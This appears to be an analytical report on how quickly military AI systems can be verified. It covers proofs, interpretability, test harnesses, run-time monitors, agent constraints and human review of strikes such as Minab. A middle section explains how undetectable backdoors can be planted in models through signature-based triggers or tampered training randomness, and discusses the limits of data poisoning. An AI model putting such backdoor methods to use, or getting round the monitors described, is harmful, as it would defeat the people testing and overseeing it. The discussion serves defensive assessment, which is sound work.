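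For simple scenes, researchers have partly solved the problem of defining which images a proof should cover. They train a second network to draw pictures from a few numbers, then specify ranges for those numbers instead of writing a formula over pixels. In one of the 2026 problem sets, the drawing network takes the distance to a vehicle on the road ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then checks that the network being tested estimates the distance roughly correctly from every picture the drawing network can produce within a given range. The proof covers only pictures that the drawing network can produce, which would not include an enemy's new camouflage.

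### Reading a model's internal workings

Even if nobody can state the property, an expert might still look inside the model and judge whether it reaches its answers in a sensible way. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, aims to make this possible. Researchers record the activity of a network's units over many inputs and look for patterns that accompany a recognisable concept. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes as expected. If suppressing the pattern for tyre tracks made a recogniser stop reporting launchers, testers would have good reason to suspect that it relied on the tracks, and could try it on launchers parked on tarmac.

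Interpretability is useful for finding faults, but certifying that a system has none is much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares certification with a problem from a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, conclude that interpretability does not yet give conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

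The judgement is plausible, though the paper reports no experiment of its own to support it. A pattern inside the model that matches "launcher" in thousands of pictures may respond to something else in an unusual one, so an explanation can fail under distribution shift just as a test result can. Researchers also usually explain only part of what a network does, and the fault may be in the rest. Finding no dangerous pattern is reassuring only if they know how often their method misses one that is there.

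Researchers can estimate a method's miss rate by planting faults and checking whether the method finds them. This work has produced some encouraging results, but also a proof that some planted faults cannot be found.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests, but the company can tell a customer how to alter the last digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan. Similarly, a military contractor could train a target recogniser that misses a tank when the image is altered slightly in a way only the contractor knows.

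Goldwasser and colleagues show two ways to hide a backdoor in a model. One works on any model and uses a digital signature, the technique that lets software check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered model checks whether certain fine details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the key, so a tester who can only run the model will not find an input on which it differs from the original. An inspector who can read the model might still notice the part that checks for signatures.

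Their other construction defeats that inspector too. The company follows the agreed training method and uses the agreed data, but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. These numbers look random but contain a hidden structure that acts as a key. Even with all the weights and training data, an inspector cannot feasibly tell whether the model is clean.

These results assume that the inspector has only a realistic amount of computing power, that the party training the model is hostile, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved that last assumption. The result for backdoors that stay hidden even under full inspection covers only two simple types of network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. So it does not show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a large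 language model.

Undetectable backdoors could also limit formal proof. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust models, in which no slight change to an input could alter the answer. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor under that method, the resulting model could be fooled near every input, but no efficient program could distinguish it from a robust one. A fast verifier that proved the honestly trained models robust and never gave a false proof would distinguish them, so no such verifier could exist for that method.

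The buyer has some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. It can supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that training followed the agreed procedure, but this takes a lot of computation and assumes that the buyer knows what the procedure should be. It can add random noise to every input, but this helps only if the buyer knows roughly how large the hidden changes are. Training the model a little further may not remove the signature backdoor, which can be built to survive it.

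An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose hidden rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. The model has to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

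In one family of rules, the defender didn't need to be given correct labels. An existing method that searches the model for triggers supplied labels good enough to reconstruct moderately complex rules, although it needed more examples as the rules became more complex. This is an achievement for inspection, but Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a rule from examples that trigger it. It doesn't show that a defender without such examples would notice a backdoor.

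The risk to a military therefore depends largely on who the attacker is. A foreign service that plants false labels in public data faces the limits that Kaneko describes, but a hostile insider at the company that trains the model could avoid them by writing the rule directly into the weights.

### Where it makes sense to require proof

In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, two former White House cyber officials, urge the Pentagon to insist on proof. They compare testing to checking a chain link by link, and argue that a proof shows the whole chain will hold, however long it is, even in conditions nobody has imagined. Their main example is a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which researchers proved properties of a quadcopter's flight software. Expert teams then tried and failed to hack it.

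The quadcopter ran conventional flight software, so its success is weak evidence about trained networks. A proof covers conditions nobody imagined only if they fall within its stated inputs and assumptions. Rajan and Ring also describe an air-defence system in the Taiwan Strait that has seconds to classify a missile while China corrupts its sensor data. A proof about the classifier might show that small distortions in the data can't change its answer, but it couldn't show that the missile was real, because it would take the data as given.

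The case for proof is much stronger for small controllers with physical inputs. The 2026 contest included 12 questions about networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that certify whether a control system stays safe. The required properties had to hold for every state within set bounds. The leading tools settled all 12 questions, proving the properties in half and finding counterexamples in the other half. The aerospace company Collins supplied, as a realistic case, 62 questions about networks that estimate how much life is left in an aircraft component, and seven tools settled them all. But proofs about controllers rely on a mathematical description of the vehicle, so engineers still need flight tests to check that description.

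Several military functions resemble these. A drone's collision avoidance and a rule against firing at coordinates inside a no-strike zone both have a few physical inputs. The ordinary code around an AI agent, such as the part that blocks an order until an officer has approved it, may also be suitable for proof. Engineers could repeat the proofs for a network the size of those in ACAS Xu within minutes of every retraining, whereas a 300-day test would have to start again. They could also prove properties of a run-time monitor, a simple mechanism that stops a larger model when it leaves set limits, even if that model is far too big for any verifier.

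## Which faster checks exist, and what can each one establish?

Formal proof is not possible for most large models, and long tests are too slow to repeat with every new version. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It leaves generative AI, including language models, to later editions.

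Quicker checks do exist, and some take only milliseconds. Each answers a much narrower question than whether the system works.

### Automated test harnesses

A test harness is software that gives a model a fixed set of tasks, records the outputs and scores them. The tasks and scoring rules together form a benchmark. Once the harness and benchmark exist, testers may be able to run a new model through thousands of tasks in hours and compare its scores with those of the model it replaces.

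In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a harness that could test any vendor's AI system. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, joined the request. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the project is called MYSTIC DEPOT. The harness must run in classified clouds and on networks with no outside connection. It must also simulate failing communications, automatically attack models with hostile prompts, and monitor them over time. Companies had about two weeks, until 24 March, to reply. No award or test result seems to have become public since.

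The request also covered benchmarks, which may be harder to build than the harness. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that vendors must break each military capability into measurable tasks, define clear scoring criteria and set baselines using open models. The benchmarks must also resist gaming, since a developer who has seen the questions can train a model on them. One defence is to keep the questions secret. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* describes a voluntary programme in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian US agency, tests models on data their developers have not seen.

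A harness speeds up test runs, but testers still need thousands of runs without a failure to show that failures are rare. Reliability also varies widely between tasks, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence about other tasks. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a benchmark on which leading models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Kane and Chaudhry also say that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of leading models for its most secret networks, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

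The Pentagon already has a toolkit for testing image recognisers, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Kitware, one of the contractors, says on its *CDAO JATIC* page that Pentagon programmes previously built their own test tools, with little guarantee that these would work together. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists what the toolkit contains. One set of tools looks for accidental patterns in a dataset that a model could use as a shortcut. If every launcher in the training pictures stood on snow, for example, a network might learn to recognise snow instead of launchers. The same set removes duplicates and estimates the lowest error rate any model could achieve on the data. Another tool alters test pictures in realistic ways, and another marks the parts of a picture that most affected the model's answer.

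These checks can expose a bad dataset or a fragile recogniser before anyone spends months on field trials. But *checkmaite*, the program that brings the tools together, handles object detection and image classification, according to its entry on PyPI, a public software library. It therefore suits the yellow boxes Maven draws around objects much better than Maven's language models or Agent Network.

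### Simulation that looks for failures

Random test scenarios mostly repeat easy cases. Testers can find failures sooner by running more of the scenarios in which they expect trouble, and then correcting for how rare those scenarios are in real use. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If scenario $x$ comes up in use with probability $f(x)$, and testers run it with probability $q(x)$, they estimate the failure rate from $N$ runs as

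$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A failure in a scenario that testers ran 100 times as often as it would occur in real use counts as one hundredth of a failure.

A radar tracker might fail half the time when heavy rain and jamming coincide, and never otherwise. If each occurs independently in 1 scenario in 100, they coincide in 1 in 10,000, and the tracker fails in 1 in 20,000. A random test of 10,000 runs would more likely than not show no failures. If testers instead run 1,000 scenarios and combine rain and jamming in half of them, they would see about 250 failures. To correct for the oversampling, each failure is given a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Random testing would need about 6.7 million runs to estimate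 the rate as precisely.

A search program can look for the bad combination so that testers don't have to guess it. It can start from near misses and keep varying the scenario until the system fails. Engineers used one such method, adaptive stress testing, to find simulated near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu.

The method is much weaker at showing that no other failures exist. In the radar example, only 500 of the runs tested ordinary conditions. With no failures in those runs, the upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary conditions is 0.6 per cent, which is 120 times the rate the testers measured.

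The estimate also depends on $f(x)$, which someone has to supply. If the enemy prefers to jam in heavy rain, the two might coincide in 1 scenario in 100, and the real failure rate would be 1 in 200. Engineers could not detect this from the simulation. The simulator might also model the radar's returns incorrectly, so that the tracker fails only in simulation or, worse, only in the real world. A failure found in simulation is still useful, because engineers can try to reproduce it on real equipment. The failure rate is harder to trust, especially for planning agents, whose simulator would have to imitate enemy commanders.

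### Run-time monitors

In the 1990s, software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a well-known design for run-time monitors. A complex controller, which nobody has verified, does the normal work. A simple controller stands by, and engineers have proved that it can keep the vehicle safe starting from any state in some set $S$. Many times a second, the monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's next command would put the vehicle in. The command goes through if that state is in $S$; otherwise, the simple controller takes over while the vehicle is still in $S$.

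Since the proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, engineers can replace the complex controller without redoing it.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft works on the same principle. The US Air Force has flown it on F-16s since 2014. A computer uses a digital terrain map to repeatedly calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the computer performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It intervenes only at almost the last moment, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out.

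The complex controller here is a human pilot, which makes the example more convincing because nobody can verify a pilot by inspecting his brain either. The monitor can work without information about why he is diving. It requires an accurate map and a reliable estimate of the aircraft's position, and it doesn't protect against missiles.

Ground-collision avoidance depends on a danger that can be measured and predicted, and on a response that is nearly always safe. A target recommendation has none of these features. To check whether a recommended building houses a missile launcher, the monitor would have to solve the same problem as the decision system.

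Military decision systems also have no safe fallback equivalent to an aircraft pulling up. Holding fire is usually the right default in peacetime, but in war it may leave an enemy launcher free to fire on friendly troops. In missile warning, suppressing a true alert and passing on a false one could both be disastrous. Referring the case to an officer is only a partial solution, because the officer then has to check the output in whatever time is left. A monitor can still enforce limits on recommendations, such as blocking any strike on coordinates inside a no-strike zone, but it can't tell whether the zone is in the right place.

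### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some software is meant to warn users when an input is unlike a system's training data. It compares a new picture, or the network's internal response to it, with a record of the training set and returns a score for how unusual the picture is. This can take milliseconds. Other tools compare whole batches of data. DataEval (2026), which supplies JATIC's dataset tools, can monitor incoming data for shifts that might affect a model already in use. Batch comparison is good for detecting broad changes, such as the arrival of winter, but it may miss a single decoy.

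A system can label an unfamiliar picture correctly and a familiar-looking one incorrectly. Familiarity scores can also fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how likely a picture was. The networks rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs they had been trained on.

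Conformal prediction returns a list of possible labels, such as "truck or launcher", with a mathematical guarantee of how often the list will contain the right answer. Testers set aside, say, 999 labelled pictures that the network did not train on. For each, they calculate an error score, for example 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label. They take the 950th smallest score as a threshold. For a new picture, the software lists every label whose error score is no higher than the threshold.

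If the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, its correct label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among them all. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being in the lowest 950, in which case the list includes the correct label. In general, for an input $X$ with true label $Y$ and list $C(X)$,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user accepts, here 5 per cent. The guarantee holds for any network, however large or poor, although a poor one produces longer lists. It requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

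Distribution shift breaks that condition. If the enemy introduces new camouflage, the new pictures will tend to have higher error scores than the 999, so they no longer rank evenly among them. Even a change in the weather can lower the 95 per cent, because it is an average over all conditions. Suppose one picture in seven shows bad weather, and the list contains the right label 99 per cent of the time in good weather but only 71 per cent in bad. The average is 95 per cent, but it drops to 85 per cent in a campaign with bad weather half the time. Statisticians can adjust the threshold if they know how the mix of pictures has changed, but an enemy will try to keep them from finding out.

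Even without a shift, an analyst who read "95 per cent" as the chance that a particular alert was right could be badly misled. Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. It labels all 10 correctly, but also lists 40 buses only as launchers. The lists are wrong for only 0.4 per cent of vehicles, well within the guarantee, yet four out of five launcher alerts are false.

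### The DARPA programmes

DARPA has set up two programmes on these problems. AI Quantified (AIQ), announced in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do. If it succeeds, testers might be able to infer performance on a class of problems from measurements on some of them. They would still have to define the class, a difficulty that also limits formal proof.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) followed in 2025. It aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems as an enemy would, including by deceiving their sensors and corrupting their data. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If the team finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on the team's skill, access and time.

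Public accounts of both programmes mostly describe aims, and neither programme seems to have published a result that would let a commander approve a system faster. The accounts are better evidence of what DARPA thinks is missing than of a working method.

### Narrower claims about AI agents

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about how an AI agent will behave in military command. They think testers could support several narrower claims once the methods for doing so mature.

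Testers can define a **bounded mission envelope**, which means claiming that an agent is fit for one role in stated conditions. A hypothetical claim is "This agent proposes fuel deliveries within one brigade, from four named databases, while communications are working." Testers then sample scenarios from that range and report how much of it they covered. Such a claim is far easier to test than "supports the commander", and it gives the commander a clear reason to stop using the agent when the conditions no longer hold. However, if the agent handles fuel well, people will soon want to use it for ammunition, which is outside the tested range.

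Testers can write rules about the order of an agent's actions, rather than marking only its final plan. For example, a rule might require the agent to consult the no-strike list before it proposes a target. Software can check a log against such a rule in seconds, however the agent worded its answer. This avoids much of the trouble with using a second language model as the marker. Richard and colleagues note that such a model's verdict can change when testers reword the marking instructions without altering their meaning. However, the check only establishes whether the agent followed the rules, and a plan that follows them all can still be bad.

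**Executable constraints** use a checker between the model and its tools to block forbidden actions before they happen. In one design, engineers formally verify a policy on permitted actions before the agent enters service, so each action then needs only a quick comparison with the policy. Such a policy can include "send no order without an officer's approval" but not "avoid escalation", because nobody can state exactly which actions count as escalation. Some researchers propose weaker contracts that an agent need only satisfy with a stated probability. These are more realistic for a language model, but they bring back the problem of measuring rare failures.

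Testers can **measure run-to-run variation** by repeating one task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording how much the agent's steps and results differ. Without this baseline, they can't tell whether an odd result in service reflects a change in the agent or its normal variation. An average across tasks can hide a consistent failure, because an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs might always handle nine tasks and always fail the tenth. An agent can also give the same wrong result every time, so low variation doesn't show that its results are correct.

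Monitors can use the baseline to look for changes in the agent after deployment. Some monitors update the baseline as they run, but Richard and colleagues warn that these can come to treat a slow decline as normal. One remedy they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved, periodically give it a sample of the live agent's inputs, and compare how the two behave. A difference would show that accumulated memory had changed the live agent's behaviour, but not whether the change was for the worse.

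Richard and colleagues want a named person to own the remaining uncertainty and set conditions under which the evidence expires. These could include a new model, a new subagent or a measured change in behaviour. In a related arrangement, US medical-device regulators can approve a limited range of a manufacturer's future changes in advance. The self-assessment questions for programme staff in *Testing and Evaluation*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, include whether they have clear indicators for retiring a system. Richard and colleagues regard how much change should trigger a new test as a main unsolved problem. An officer who set the threshold too low might have to switch the agent off in the middle of a battle.

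Many of the methods behind these claims come from papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and nobody has validated them in military command. Executable constraints look the most usable now, because they rely on ordinary software that engineers can read and test. Methods for detecting gradual changes in an agent's behaviour seem much further from being usable.

### Does any quick check cover overall judgement?

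Some rapid ways to verify military AI systems exist. A monitor can stop an aircraft from flying into the ground, and a checker can stop an agent from sending an unapproved order, both faster than a person could react. The claim that no rapid check exists is much stronger for overall judgement, such as whether a recommended strike is wise or whether a rival's troop movements mean an attack.

The trials of human-AI teams in the MYSTIC DEPOT request come closest to testing this. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes the requirement that testers find out whether people and AI together achieve better mission outcomes than either does alone. A harness could collect the results automatically, but enough officers still have to work through realistic scenarios, with and without the system, to show a difference. Someone also has to decide which outcomes were better, which is feasible for finding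 trucks but much harder for advice in a crisis, where experts may disagree about the right answer even years later.

Browne and Bailey propose a broader assessment with five criteria: the system's alignment with commanders' intentions, the test evidence, governance, data and the readiness of its users. Assessors would then notice an untrained crew even if the system had a good accuracy score. The criteria organise human judgement but don't replace it, and Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible in an open-ended environment.

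A more promising answer is to combine many narrow checks so that together they cover most possible failures. Aviation gets much of its safety this way, but its engineers learned which checks they needed from decades of accident investigations, and hazards such as terrain don't adapt to those checks as an adversary can. Military planners have no comparable record for AI agents, so an agent could pass every check on their list and still fail in a serious way that none of them covers. One good decoy may also fool several checks at once.

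The times below are rough and exclude building the benchmark, simulator or rules, which can take far longer than running the check.

| Method | Time needed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test harness | Hours to days per model | Scores on set tasks, comparable between vendors | Other tasks, and very rare failures |
| JATIC image tools | Minutes to hours | Flaws in a dataset, and sensitivity to realistic changes in pictures | Language models and agents |
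| Failure-seeking simulation | Hours to days | Examples of failure, and their rate if the simulator is right | Failures elsewhere, and errors in the simulator |
| Simplex-style monitor | Milliseconds | The vehicle stays within proven limits | Whether the mission or target is right |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Milliseconds for one input, longer for a batch | An input or batch looks unlike the training data | Whether the output is correct |
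| Conformal prediction | Milliseconds after calibration | How often the list contains the right label, on average | Any single alert, and conditions that have changed |
| Attack by a red team | Days to months | Particular weaknesses exist | Weaknesses the team missed |
| Rules on an agent's sequence of steps | Seconds per log | The agent followed the stated procedure | Whether the plan is good |
| Executable constraints | Usually well under a second per action | The checker blocks actions that break its rules | Harmful actions that no rule covers |
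| Repeated runs of an agent | Hours to days | Normal variation on the tested tasks | Whether consistent answers are right |
| Trials of human-AI teams | Weeks to months | Whether the system improves results in the scenarios tried | Crises unlike those scenarios |

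## Can a human operator check an output in the time available?

No quick automatic check can establish that a recommended strike is right, so armed forces leave that judgement to people. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds on average. At 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, which about 63 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift.

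The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the 86 seconds is the pace of the strikes, which is weak evidence of how long anyone had to review them. Planners picked these targets in advance. The New Indian Express, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, after diplomatic talks collapsed. Thirteen analysts could do the 500 hours of checking in five days.

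After the first day, the pace fell to an average of about 410 targets a day, based on The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report that US Central Command had hit 5,500 by 11 March. Checking that many would take 26 analysts. The pace could also rise much higher. Kane and Chaudhry cite Manson's book on Project Maven for a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would take 313 analysts to check.

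These are small numbers for the US armed forces, even if several specialists each have to spend half an hour on every target, but the right specialists may not be available. Before the war, the Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. At half an hour per target, ten people could divide up 1,000 targets and check them in just over six working days, while one person would need about three months.

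Reviewers also need data they can use to spot mistakes. US planners seem to have lacked both the staff and the data on the first day of the war.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media give higher, conflicting figures. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) relays a total of 168 dead, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays 168 children and 14 teachers.

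The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The IRGC still had a naval base less than 100 yards away. Military Times reports that Amnesty International compared satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school seems to have had its own entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and posted on social media, so a person with an internet connection could have found out what it was.

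The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Washington has not accepted responsibility. As of June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base. In July President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

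### What officials have told reporters

Public evidence shows that the building was a school and had been one for years. How it got onto a target list is much less certain, because the explanation comes from officials, mostly anonymous, describing an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Several news organisations have spoken to such officials, and their accounts broadly agree.

For years, the main US targeting database listed the site as an IRGC facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the targeting database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated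 replacement is years behind schedule.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That report is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture of the football pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the people who looked at it may not have recognized what they saw.

The site still had the wrong label when it went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target, and confidence that it was a military site remained high at every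 stage.

No civilian-harm specialist looked at it, and the rules did not require one to. The rules also let commanders decide whether to order target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether it took place.

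Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If this is right, a fast automatic check worked, but nobody acted on its warnings.

Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon staff understood within hours of the strike what had gone wrong. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an official who said that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. So the information needed to remove the school from the list was probably available before the strike, but no one looked for it until afterward.

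### Was the software at fault?

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence the company's software was at fault, and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it. Former military officials who spoke to the news site Semafor blamed people for feeding Maven stale data. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, contrary to many early accounts.

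People created the wrong label and left it uncorrected before Maven processed it, so even a recogniser that had passed 29,960 tests without a failure would not have changed the outcome. No published account shows that Maven misread an image or invented a target. NDTV's headline, which attributes the strike to an "AI kill chain", therefore goes further than the evidence.

The software may still have mattered, because people who expect a machine to catch mistakes may look less carefully themselves, even if its makers never promised that it would catch any. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has since made a sensible change to Maven, which now re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, roughly as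 some of the staff thought it already did.

The inquiry might settle whether anyone would have checked the site more carefully without Maven. Officials familiar with it say it has been effectively complete for months. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covers the plan. The elections took place on 3 November, but as of 22 November the Pentagon had still given no cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional report that relays The Atlantic. Iran says it has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries, which might make documents public, but probably not soon.

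There is also no good public evidence about Maven's overall effect on civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But a rise in deaths after the military began using the software wouldn't show that the software caused it, since heavier bombing would also increase deaths.

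### Why a second check needs different evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the records behind a target list are wrong. A list of 1,000 then contains 20 wrong targets. A reviewer who checks each target against the record it came from will catch none of them, because the two will always match. If the reviewer instead looks at fresh imagery and catches 90 per cent of the errors, 2 wrong targets remain on the list.

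More reviewers help only if their mistakes are independent. If each misses a fraction $m$ of the errors, and one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with another's, then $k$ reviewers together miss a fraction $m^k$. Five reviewers who each caught 90 per cent would let through one wrong target in 5 million. But some errors will fool everyone, because all the reviewers rely on the same evidence. If a share $\beta$ of the errors is of this kind, and the list has $N$ targets with an error rate of $e$, the number of errors left is

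$$Ne\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m^k\big]$$

With $\beta$ at one half, five reviewers would miss 10 of the 20 errors, and fifty reviewers would also miss 10. Engineers use a similar formula for backup pumps and generators that can fail together. At Minab, five kinds of staff seem to have started from the same label, so the length of the chain made little difference to whether they would catch an error in that label.

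The United States had made this mistake before, without any AI. In May 1999 its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong address for the Yugoslav arms agency they meant to hit. Staff had checked the target, but George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets held the embassy's correct location.

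Independent checks also produce false alarms. If the reviewer with fresh imagery wrongly questions 5 per cent of the 980 sound targets, that adds 49 targets to the 18 real errors. Nearly three-quarters of the 67 targets that then need a second look are sound. A commander with a deadline may start approving flagged targets without that second look, which could be how people at the Pentagon came to ignore alerts about old intelligence.

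Some independent evidence is quick to check. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. This might take seconds per target, and could well have flagged a school with its own website. The comparison could not establish on its own whether a target was valid, since an enemy could list a barracks as a school. Palantir's new re-examination feature will help most if it can reach sources outside the main database, because software could not have used the 2019 note without access to the system that held it.

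### When there really are only seconds

Planners had days to review the Minab site, but air-defence crews may have only a minute to check an output. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a battery misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile.

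A British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it had no link to the wider network, which might have helped the crew identify the object. The crew could accept or reject the classification on the screen, but had almost nothing independent to check it against. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with little on spotting false alarms.

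The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That makes sense under heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot batteries. The Board noted that this gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

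Checks can also be brief by choice. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that used intelligence data to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew that around 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

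One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. But what the officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. An officer who checks only whether the target is a man will catch a wrong identification if the target is a woman, but will miss every man the software has wrongly marked.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also says that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, it attributes the way Lavender was used to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing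 to accept. The 20-second figure therefore rests on disputed testimony, and nobody outside the Israeli military can verify how long a typical review took.

### How readily do people accept bad advice?

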